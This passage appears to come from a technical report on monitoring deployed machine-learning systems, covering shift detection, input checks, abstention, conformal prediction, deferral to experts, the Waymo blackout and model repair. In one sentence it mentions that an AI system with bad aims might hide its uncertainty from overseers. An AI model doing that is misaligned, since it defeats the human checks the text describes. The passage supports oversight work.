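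Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model that predicts heart disease moved between hospitals. The second used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, and the third used microscope slides of lymph nodes from hospitals with different staining and imaging. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm with batches of 50 inputs and a 10% false-alarm rate.

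| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two-sample test raised an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance, while both disagreement methods usually detected the problem. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets, but it must train more models on the live inputs and needs the original training data. D3M's results also varied widely between runs. On the heart data, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that installed one copy could get a much less reliable monitor than the average suggests.

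Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, as intended. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the live data, which clearly reduced its performance. All the methods they compared detected this shift, so D3M's advantage at this hospital was raising few alarms when the model was working well.

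The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M and require the correct answers to stay the same, so D3M could not distinguish world A from world B. The alternative sets of answers come from models that differ only in their final layer, and these models can all make the same mistake. If the thyroid software records that a patient on amiodarone doesn't take it, every model receives an ordinary-looking record of a patient who needs no test, and nothing in it would make them disagree.

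D3M also does not solve the problem of repeated testing. Its false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a daily check at 5% would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Because the special final layer is part of the model, a hospital that buys a finished model would need the vendor's help to use D3M.

### Correcting predicted answers with a few real ones

A small number of correct answers makes it possible to estimate the error rate without assuming that the link between inputs and answers has held. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such answers with predicted ones from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

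error rate = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), ỹ)]

Here f(x) is the monitored model's answer to input x, ỹ is the second model's answer, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. The first sum covers the N cases without a known correct answer and measures how often the two models disagree. The second sum covers the n cases with a known correct answer and measures how far the disagreement rate differs from the true error rate.

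Suppose the two models disagree on 8% of 1,500 unchecked photographs. Specialists examine another 100 eyes and find that the monitored model was wrong on 15, while the two models disagreed on 9. The monitored model's estimated error rate is 8% + (15% − 9%) = 14%.

The specialists' results alone would give 15%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If 8 of the 9 disagreements were real errors, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Without the second model, the specialists would have to examine about 157 eyes instead of 100 to get the same precision. The gain is larger when the second model is more accurate. A poor second model does not bias the estimate, and the method can use past data to give its answers less weight.

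The correction is unbiased only if the checked cases are a random sample of the live ones. In the eye clinic, where specialists examine only flagged patients, the correction would not account for diseased eyes that both models grade as healthy. The clinic would still need a random audit, though perhaps a smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues feed the combined estimate into the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In their experiments, each time step supplied one case with a correct answer and 15 without. In one test, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. In another, they monitored a small language model answering questions and introduced harder questions from step 200.

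| | Noisy images | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error passes the tolerated limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with predicted and correct answers | step 760 | step 500 |
| Alarm with correct answers only | step 800 | step 530 |

In the image test, a method that used no correct answers raised no alarm during the experiment. Adding predicted answers shortened the delay between the error rate passing the limit and the alarm by 20% for images and 12% for questions. Even after this improvement, a clinic that audited one patient a day would wait more than five months for an alarm with the image test's delay and more than seven with the question test's. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a clinic that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer.

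In the question-answering test, a stronger second model raised the alarm earlier, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model. The monitored model was also a Qwen model, and Zhang and colleagues chose the harder questions because another Qwen model had failed them. Related models may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement hides the error. The specialists' sample corrects for this on average, but the predicted answers then add little precision.

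### Separating a new population from a broken pipeline

An alarm does not identify the cause of the change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The service's data may show that people are listening less. If they are, more of them will probably cancel. But the software may instead have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case those users are as active as before and no more likely to leave.

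A change in the population and a recording fault can produce the same change in the recorded inputs, but they require different ways of estimating the model's performance. Reweighting old cases to match the new mix suits a change in the population. For a recording fault, a method called optimal transport can match each new record to a similar old one and use the old record's correct answer. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags.

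| Cause of the shift | Error if one assumes no change | Error with reweighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong explanation was worse than ignoring the shift. When both causes were present, each method was again less accurate than assuming nothing had changed.

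Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old cases with known answers. The pipeline must record facts about its own operation, such as whether it found a matching record, how old the data were and which software version ran. The maintainer then damages the old records the way the pipeline now damages new ones. For example, if age is missing from 60% of live records, she removes it from 60% of the old ones and lets the software fill the gaps as usual. She then reweights the old cases so that the undamaged fields match the current population, runs the model and scores its answers.

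For the thyroid model, she could give amiodarone its new code in old records, then convert them with the faulty live software. The model would stop flagging patients on the drug, and she could use the known answers to count how many of them needed a test.

The method can also estimate the benefit of a repair:

gain from repair = estimated performance with the fault removed − estimated performance now

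Both estimates use the current population and leave every other known fault unrepaired, because the benefit of one repair can depend on those other faults.

The researchers tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and three sets of dated records, adding the faults themselves. On the twelve datasets, with missing-data faults, the combined method's estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best in the other tests too, but for one measure of a loan-default model, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

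In a simulated twelve-week case at the music service, the method helped rank repairs. In week 6, a changed code for payment methods mattered more than the many records that failed to match users' profiles. The failed matches looked serious, but repairing them would have helped little. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the model's F1 score.

However, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. Users with the same recorded data may have become more likely to leave, which reweighting cannot reproduce. Correct answers arrived after 37 days, so the maintainers would have had an estimate that looked normal for more than a month.

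### From simulated shifts to working systems

Few monitoring methods have evidence from live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as company publications. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

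Controlled experiments are useful because researchers who create a shift know when it began and how much harm it did. But they usually test a method on shifts they already know are harmful, whereas a hospital may have no harmful shift in most weeks. Suppose a harmful shift is present in one week out of a hundred. If a detector had D3M's detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 (74%) and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 7% of its weekly alarms would be real, because weeks without a harmful shift are so much more common.

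Many of the tests also assume that cases are independent, but patients in one clinic are not. Fifty photographs from the same morning share a nurse, a lamp and a camera. If the brightness of any two has a correlation of only 0.1, all fifty carry about as much information on average brightness as eight or nine independent photographs. A simple test of that average that treats all fifty as independent would raise a false alarm about 42% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. A maintainer can reduce this error by comparing whole days instead of single photographs, but then needs many more days of data.

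The faults in the 2026 study by Leest and colleagues were also easier to handle than many real ones. In the main experiments, the method was given the identity of the fault and the records needed to reproduce it. By contrast, staff at Brigham and Women's needed old backup tapes to find out what had happened to the lead-testing rule. The method's estimates became less accurate when Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and gave it information about only some of them. They also note that real pipelines may have many more steps between the source data and the model.

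### What monitoring teams do

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Teams in six of the groups tracked summaries of the model's predictions, such as the share that were positive, and teams in five tracked the model's inputs. Teams in only three said they tracked accuracy, which they could do when correct answers came back.

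Extensive monitoring produced many false alarms. One team therefore treated a shift as important only when several signals moved together, for example when more values were missing from a feature and the predictions also changed. If two independent signals each gave a false alarm on 5% of days, the false alarms would coincide only about once a year. Real signals are seldom independent, because one harmless change can affect several of them. The rule would also miss the thyroid fault, in which no value is missing because the software records a zero.

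Finding the cause often took longer than noticing the symptom. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that brought in its data. The team recorded software versions and settings, but had no automatic way to link changes in them to shifts in its monitoring data. Naveed and colleagues found that the tools they reviewed similarly automate much of the detection but leave much of the investigation and response to people.

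Many teams still depended on someone noticing a strange result. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of the team's data. The sample was small and included no hospitals. People who volunteer to discuss monitoring may also work for organisations that take it more seriously than most.

Some teams had turned their knowledge of the subject into simple checks. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with either the population or the model. Such checks take little effort and need no correct answers, but someone still has to find out whether the population or the model has changed.

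## Checking inputs, declining to answer and handing cases to people

A monitor that compares batches of cases may take weeks to raise an alarm, and by then people have acted on the system's answers. Other safeguards work on each case before anyone acts on it. Software can check the input before the model receives it, and the system can decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person (deferral). Each of these makes work for somebody, so a shift that makes many cases doubtful at once can overload the staff.

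### What an input specification catches

An input specification lists each field's type, unit, permitted codes and range, and whether the field may be empty. It can also set limits for a whole batch, such as the expected number of records. The small example below is for a model that assesses patients on heart drugs, and its limits are illustrative.

| Field | Rule | A fault it catches | A wrong value that passes |
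|---|---|---|---|
| Drug code | On the model's list of known codes | A new code that nobody has added | The valid code of a different drug |
| Daily dose of amiodarone | A number in milligrams, from 50 to 1,600 | 200,000, from a system that sends micrograms | 400 instead of 200 |
| Potassium | A number from 1.5 to 10 millimoles per litre | The word "hemolyzed" | 4.3 instead of 3.4 |
| Date of birth | Year, month, day; never blank | 1961-25-03 | 1961-04-03 for someone born on 4 March |
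| Takes amiodarone | Yes or no; "yes" for 3% to 7% of patients each week | A week with no "yes" at all | "No" for one patient who takes it |
| Number of records | Equal to the number the sender reports | A file cut off at its last row | A patient whom the sender left out |

Which faults a rule catches depends on its details. The drug-code rule would have caught the renumbering of amiodarone in Boston only if the alert had its own list of known codes, because a list shared with the drug database would have included the new code automatically. A range check on daily totals would probably have missed the English spreadsheet error, because the totals looked plausible. Comparing the number of cases sent with the number received would have caught it.

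Many wrong values look like right ones. Swapping the day and the month produces an impossible date for 221 of the 365 days in a year, which a format check catches. For 12 days the swap changes nothing, and for the other 132 it produces a valid but wrong date. Comparing fields catches some of these errors. A record that lists amiodarone among the patient's drugs but has "no" in the amiodarone field must contain a mistake, even though each entry is valid on its own.

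Google was running such checks routinely by 2019. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of the company's product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty it identifies is that machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when data arrive in an unexpected form. It lists early detection of errors and savings in engineers' time among the system's benefits, though this is the company's account of its own tool. Similar software is now openly available. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, has a component that, according to its documentation, checks both training data and live data and can automatically draft a specification from existing data.

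An automatic draft saves work, but it treats whatever is in the existing data as normal. If the live feed had already been sending zeros for a month, the draft would permit zeros, so someone who knows what the fields mean has to read it.

Strict rules also reject good records. If a record has 40 fields and each rule wrongly rejects one good record in 1,000, the specification will reject about 3.9% of good records, or 78 out of 2,000, assuming the mistakes are independent. Some of these will belong to the sickest patients. A maintainer who narrowed the potassium range to catch more typing errors would also block the records of patients whose potassium really was dangerously high. Sending such a record to a person, with a message that names the field and the rule, is safer than discarding it or filling the gap with an average. The Thai nurses got no such explanation when the system rejected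 their photographs.

### When declining costs less than answering

An input can pass every check and still be too difficult for the model. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the automatic recognition of printed characters, determines when the system should decline. It should answer only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of declining:

(1 − p) · E < D

The system should answer when p, the probability that the model's best answer is right, is greater than 1 − D/E, where E is the cost of an error and D is the cost of declining, such as a specialist's time. If an error costs ten times as much as a specialist's review, the system should answer only when p exceeds 90%.

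Some errors are often worse than others, so each answer needs its own threshold. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed eye disease, 5 to a needless referral and 2 to a specialist's review. If q is the probability of disease, the expected loss is 100q for the answer "healthy" and 5(1 − q) for "diseased". "Healthy" has a lower expected loss than a review when q is below 2%, and "diseased" does when q is above 60%. Every case in between should go to the specialist, including one with a 95% predicted probability of being healthy.

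Raising the threshold reduces errors among the cases the system answers, but the system answers fewer cases. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical model that makes 55 errors when it answers all 1,000 cases.

| Confidence required | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 950 | 35 | 3.7% | 50 |
| 90% | 850 | 15 | 1.8% | 150 |
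| 99% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 |

The first 50 reviews remove 20 errors, or one for every 2.5 reviews. Moving from 90% to 99% removes only 12 more errors and takes another 250 reviews, or about 21 per error. These counts hold only if the reviewers are always right.

The rule depends on p being accurate, and a model can be overconfident on changed inputs. If the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time after a shift, they still pass the 90% threshold. With the costs above, each of these answers has an expected cost of two reviews, so the system should have declined to answer.

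Language models have a related problem even without a shift. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for conversation, the stated probabilities did not match the share of correct answers, and the match was no better in more capable models. Answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. A maintainer who sets the threshold at 90% therefore cannot assume that nine in ten of the answers just above it are right. She can still use the ranking by testing thresholds on cases with known answers and choosing one with an acceptable error rate.

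Instructing a model to decline can help too. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut supervised, 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. When the models were told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores. Plaut notes that the gain might come from any reminder about safety rather than from the option to quit.

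### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer, a system can give a set of possible answers that is large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction does this without requiring the model's probabilities to be accurate. For a target of 90%, a common version works as follows:

1. The maintainer takes n cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training.
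2. For each case, the software calculates the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. The software ranks the scores and finds the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th lowest. Call it c.
4. For a new case, the software lists every answer whose own score, 1 − its probability, is no higher than c.

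If c is 0.85, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. An eye photograph with probabilities of 97% for no disease, 2% for mild disease and 1% for severe disease gets a single grade, "none". A photograph with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets two grades, "none" and "mild", and the clinic can send it to a specialist.

If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct answer. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely.

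The 90% is an average over all cases and may not hold for those with a single grade. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get a single grade, and it is wrong for 96 of them. The other 200 get longer lists, 4 of which omit the right grade. In total, 100 of the 1,000 lists are wrong, which meets the target, but the error rate among the 800 patients who never reach a specialist is 12%. A clinic that wants to limit that rate has to measure it directly.

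A new camera or a different group of patients breaks exchangeability. If the model gives the correct grade a probability below 15% in 30% of the new photographs, 30% of the lists will omit the correct grade, and no one will be able to tell from the lists alone.

Adaptive versions adjust the lists as correct answers come in. One simple rule is

a(t+1) = a(t) + g · [α − m(t)]

α is the long-run error rate the clinic wants, here 10%, and a(t) is the error rate the software aims for on case t. m(t) is 1 if the list for case t omitted the correct answer and 0 if it included it, and g controls the size of each adjustment. With g at 0.01, each miss lowers the next target by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the lists longer. Each success raises it by 0.1 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

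This brings the average miss rate close to 10% however the inputs change. If a starts at 10%, the average after T cases is within (0.9 + g)/(g · T) of the goal, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. The average can still be close to 10% if a month with too many misses is followed by a month of needlessly long lists. Each adjustment also requires the correct answer, so a clinic that learns of its errors a year later will adjust a year later. If the model has become very poor, the lists may grow until they contain every grade, which accurately reflects the model's uncertainty but leaves all the work to the specialists.

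### Learning when a person is likely to do better

In its basic form, Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty, but reviewers are more useful on some cases than on others. A specialist may read blurred images far better than the model but do no better on images with very small lesions. The best rule for the pair is for the model to defer a case when the person is more likely than the model to get it right.

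Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to predict and to defer at the same time. Their method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the developers need the correct answer y and the answer the expert gave. In its basic form, the training then minimises

loss = −ln p(y) − h · ln p(defer)

where h is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. The model always gains by giving a high probability to the correct answer, and it gains by giving a high probability to "defer" only on cases that the expert got right.

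Among many similar cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability proportional to how often that answer is correct, and "defer" a probability proportional to how often the expert is right. Suppose 70% of similar patients are diseased, 30% are healthy, and the expert is right 80% of the time. Dividing each figure by their total of 180% gives 39% for "diseased", 17% for "healthy" and 44% for "defer", so the case goes to the expert. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, "diseased" would get 44% and "defer" 38%, so the model would answer. Mozannar and Sontag call the loss consistent because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the rule with the fewest errors for the model and expert together.

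A hospital that has bought a finished model may be unable to retrain it. CoDoC, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, learns a separate deferral rule from the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the ground truth for each past case. If clinicians were right more often than the model on past cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the rule would send new cases with scores in that range to clinicians.

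Both methods learn from people's past performance, which can change as much as the inputs can. The specialist whose answers trained the rule may leave. Her successor will see only the difficult cases, perhaps in a hurry, and a record of accuracy on ordinary cases is little help in predicting her accuracy on these. If the earlier specialists saw the model's answer before giving theirs, automation bias will also have affected the data. After a change of camera, the rule may keep sending blurred images to a specialist who can no longer read them, or fail to send images that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

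A rule that minimises errors also doesn't limit how many cases it defers. Researchers have begun to work on this. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on controlling how deferral distributes the workload, and other work on conditions that change over time.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Learned deferral needs records of how people handled similar cases. Plaut argues that a system should also recognise when it has no similar cases and ask for help. He starts from the observation that developers rarely release a system that misbehaves in testing, so harmful behaviour after release often results from a difference between the two settings. He then considers three other remedies and finds each insufficient:

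- **Training on everything:** Developers cannot cover every situation, because some don't exist until after release.
- **Always generalising correctly:** The training data may not determine the right action. If a coffee-making robot has only ever worked on a clear table, its training is equally compatible with breaking a vase and with avoiding it.
- **Constant supervision:** People are too few and too slow to approve every action, and an automated supervisor can fail on unfamiliar cases too.

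Plaut concludes that the system should ask a person for help when it detects something unfamiliar, and act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing. He accepts that some failures have other causes, such as errors already present in testing, and that a system with bad aims might hide its uncertainty.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show mathematically when this can work. At each step t, let μ(t) be the chance that the system's action avoids an irreparable error, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding one throughout is the product

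μ(1) · μ(2) · … · μ(T)

Small risks add up in the product. If each action is safe 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely is only about 37%. The goal is to bring the system's product as close as possible to what a human mentor would achieve, while asking her about an ever smaller share of cases.

The key assumption is local generalization, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one and π(x) the mentor's action in x, then

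|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for some fixed number L. The closer the situations, the less the system can lose by reusing old advice.

This alone is not enough. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a system that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided it. The mentor's way of acting must also be simple enough to learn, in a standard technical sense from learning theory. For mentors who meet this condition, the paper gives an algorithm whose total shortfall against the mentor and rate of questions both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where one action permanently changes the situations that follow, but guarantees only that the average shortfall per step,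 rather than the total, approaches zero.

Plaut says the later algorithm, which also relies on local generalization, is not meant for practical use, because it must measure the similarity between situations perfectly. A real system measures similarity from the data it receives, and a fault like the unrecognised code for amiodarone can make a wrong record look familiar, so the system does not ask for help. The mathematical model also assumes that the mentor replies at once, never tires and never changes her approach.

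Detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult even in a simple video game. In CoinRun, a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it succeeded about 95% of the time by the end of training. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right. Plaut describes a 2026 study by Czempin and colleagues that let the program ask a mentor to take over. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple methods worked best. One asked when the program's confidence in its next move was low, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so a program stuck for a long time was likely to have asked.

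That second method works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. A system that gave the wrong drug would probably harm the patient before the method triggered a request.

### When the reviewers run out of time

Suppose a hospital's system handles 2,000 cases a day and defers 3% of them, or 60, to reviewers who can handle 80. If each case independently has a 3% chance of deferral, there will be more than 80 deferrals on only one or two days a year, so the hospital appears to have enough reviewers.

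Then the hospital replaces its cameras, and the system defers 12% of cases, or 240 a day. If B(t) is the backlog at the end of day t, N the number of cases, d the share deferred and R the number that reviewers can handle, then

B(t+1) = B(t) + d · N − R

as long as the result is not negative. The backlog grows by 160 a day and reaches 800 after five days, which is ten days of work. Suppose the maintainers fix the problem at that point and deferrals return to 60 a day. The reviewers then have room for only 20 extra cases a day, so they need another 40 working days to clear the backlog left by a five-day fault.

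The average of 60 was a poor guide because the cases were not independent. One new camera made many images doubtful on the same day. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. It limits only the long-run share of questions, so a system can meet it while sending a year's worth of questions in one afternoon.

Each of the hospital's options has a drawback. If one reviewer spends six minutes on each case, she can review 80 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all 240 would leave her two minutes for each. If maintainers instead change the threshold so that only 80 cases are deferred, the system will answer the other 160 itself. If 30% of those answers are wrong, the system will make 48 errors a day, and the wrong answers will look like any others. Letting cases wait is reasonable for a routine eye screening but not for suspected sepsis, so the reviewers should at least take the most urgent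 cases first.

However, the jump in deferrals is a good warning. The daily number typically varies by about eight by chance, so a rise from 60 to 240 is far too large to be chance, and a hospital can detect it without knowing the correct answers. The hospital can set an alarm at, for example, 100 deferrals a day, and decide in advance who will come in to help and when to switch the system off.

Plaut acknowledges that asking for help may become unworkable when each supervisor has too many systems to oversee. He responds that nobody should deploy a system in a high-stakes setting unless they can supervise it at least partly, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy systems without that supervision.

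### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

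According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some traffic lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for human help rose well above their usual level and replies slowed, so cars waited for answers, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops caused by traffic jams and routine delays, not just dark signals, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number caused by waiting for confirmation.

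The city reports in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call and that the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

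Emergency dispatchers trying to report stuck cars also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and the city says they spent most of that time on hold. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The surge therefore overloaded the hotline, a channel for correcting problems, as well as the remote workers' queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law would require such hotlines to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds by July 2026.

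Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account. The designers had planned for dark traffic lights, and stopping one car to send a query about a dark light is a sensible precaution. Queries from hundreds of cars within an hour created a different problem, which a car cannot detect from its own intersection alone. Stopping was also no longer a safe fallback once the stopped cars blocked other vehicles, which weakens the general advice to do nothing until help arrives.

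Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many people were answering them that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars had asked at once and all 70 workers had been free to reply, each worker would have had about 12 requests. It is difficult to compare Waymo with other companies. A report from Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the whole industry for its lack of transparency about remote assistance and found large differences in safety practices.

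Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing that KQED covered, a Waymo manager said the company could add remote workers to meet demand, but another could not say how many it had added for emergencies.

Reducing the requests shortens the queue but removes a human check from some crossings. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers had been telling cars to wait, and how serious the danger was when they did. A hospital with too many deferrals could check its own records in the same way before raising a threshold. If reviewers changed the system's answer in only one of the last 500 cases of some kind, and that one wasn't a missed cancer, they could probably stop reviewing that kind.

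## Repairing a deployed system without introducing new errors

Extra reviewers can limit the harm from a fault for a while, but maintainers still have to fix it. A hasty repair can leave the fault in place, make it harder to see, or break something that worked. Maintainers can avoid much of this by finding the cause before they change anything and by testing the repaired system on more than the cases that prompted the complaint.

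### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose the hospital with the invented thyroid model notices that the model now flags fewer patients. The maintainer should first save some cases from before and after the change, because staff keep correcting records and the evidence may soon be lost. For each case, she needs the raw record, the features computed from it, the model's output, and the versions of the model, software and code lists.

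Three comparisons then help to find the cause:

1. She runs the saved raw records through both the training software's conversion and the live one. If the features differ, the data connection is at fault.
2. If they match, she compares how common each kind of case is now with how common it was in the reference data. A difference suggests that the population has changed.
3. She asks specialists to judge a random sample of recent cases. If cases that look like old ones now have different correct answers, the link between input and answer has changed.

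More than one cause may be present, and the first comparison can't detect errors that are already in the raw record. If a laboratory machine reports wrong values, the two conversions will still match.

Finding the cause of a drop in a model's performance is harder in a pipeline with many steps and hundreds of fields. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) poses the research question of which combinations of component and data columns best explain the drop. Established data-cleaning methods usually look for bad rows, but a broken component can spoil a whole column.

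While a system is being repaired, someone must be able to stop it. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a model that predicts the length of hospital stays. Under the model's governance plan, appointed clinical owners could halt its use if it behaved abnormally.

Staff may not have to withdraw a harmful algorithm from every patient. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* outlines a trial design in which they withdraw it only from the group it may be harming. Those patients return to standard care, developers retrain the algorithm on data collected during the pause, and the group then rejoins the trial. The data are useful for retraining because the algorithm could not influence the group's outcomes while it was withdrawn. But the more groups analysts check, the more likely they are to see a false signal of harm in at least one. Standard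 care may also have become worse if staff are out of practice at working without the algorithm.

### Choosing a repair

| Cause | Suitable repair | Risk of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A field or code no longer arrives correctly | Restore the field and recompute the affected cases | Retraining teaches the model to do without the field |
| The disease has become rarer or more common | Adjust the probabilities | Retraining on few new cases may lose accuracy |
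| Probabilities are wrong, but the model still ranks patients well | Recalibrate | Retraining changes rankings that were sound |
| The correct answers have changed, or the model ranks new cases badly | Collect new correct answers and retrain | Recalibration leaves the bad ranking in place |
| A recent release caused the fault | Roll back to the previous version | The old version may not recognise codes introduced since |
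| No tested version works well enough | Withdraw the system | Continued use harms patients while repairs go on |

If only the disease's prevalence has changed, the maintainer can correct each probability without retraining. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If prevalence was π in the training data and is now π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, correcting for the change lowers a predicted probability of 50% to about 16%. The correction assumes that diseased patients look the same as before, and that healthy patients do too.

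Recalibration is more flexible. The maintainer takes recent cases with correct answers and fits

ln(new odds) = a + b · ln(old odds)

The prevalence correction above is the special case where b is 1 and a is about −1.7. If b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUC. If the model gives blurred images of healthy eyes higher scores than images of diseased eyes, the maintainer needs a better model or better photographs.

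### How retraining can preserve a fault

Retraining when the cause is unclear can introduce a new error, because it adapts the model to whatever data now arrive, including faulty data. In the thyroid example, the faulty connection sets z, the feature that marks patients on amiodarone, to 0 for everyone. A model retrained on these records cannot distinguish those patients from the rest. It will predict the average risk of 5.9% for every patient, which is below the 10% threshold, so nobody will get the test.

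Retraining also makes the fault harder to detect. The old model predicted 4.7% on average while 5.9% of patients had the disease, a gap that a calibration check might reveal. After retraining, the average prediction matches the observed rate. If someone later repairs the connection, z will again be 1 for patients on the drug, but the model will not have learned how z relates to the disease. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong, because untested patients may have undiagnosed thyroid disease.

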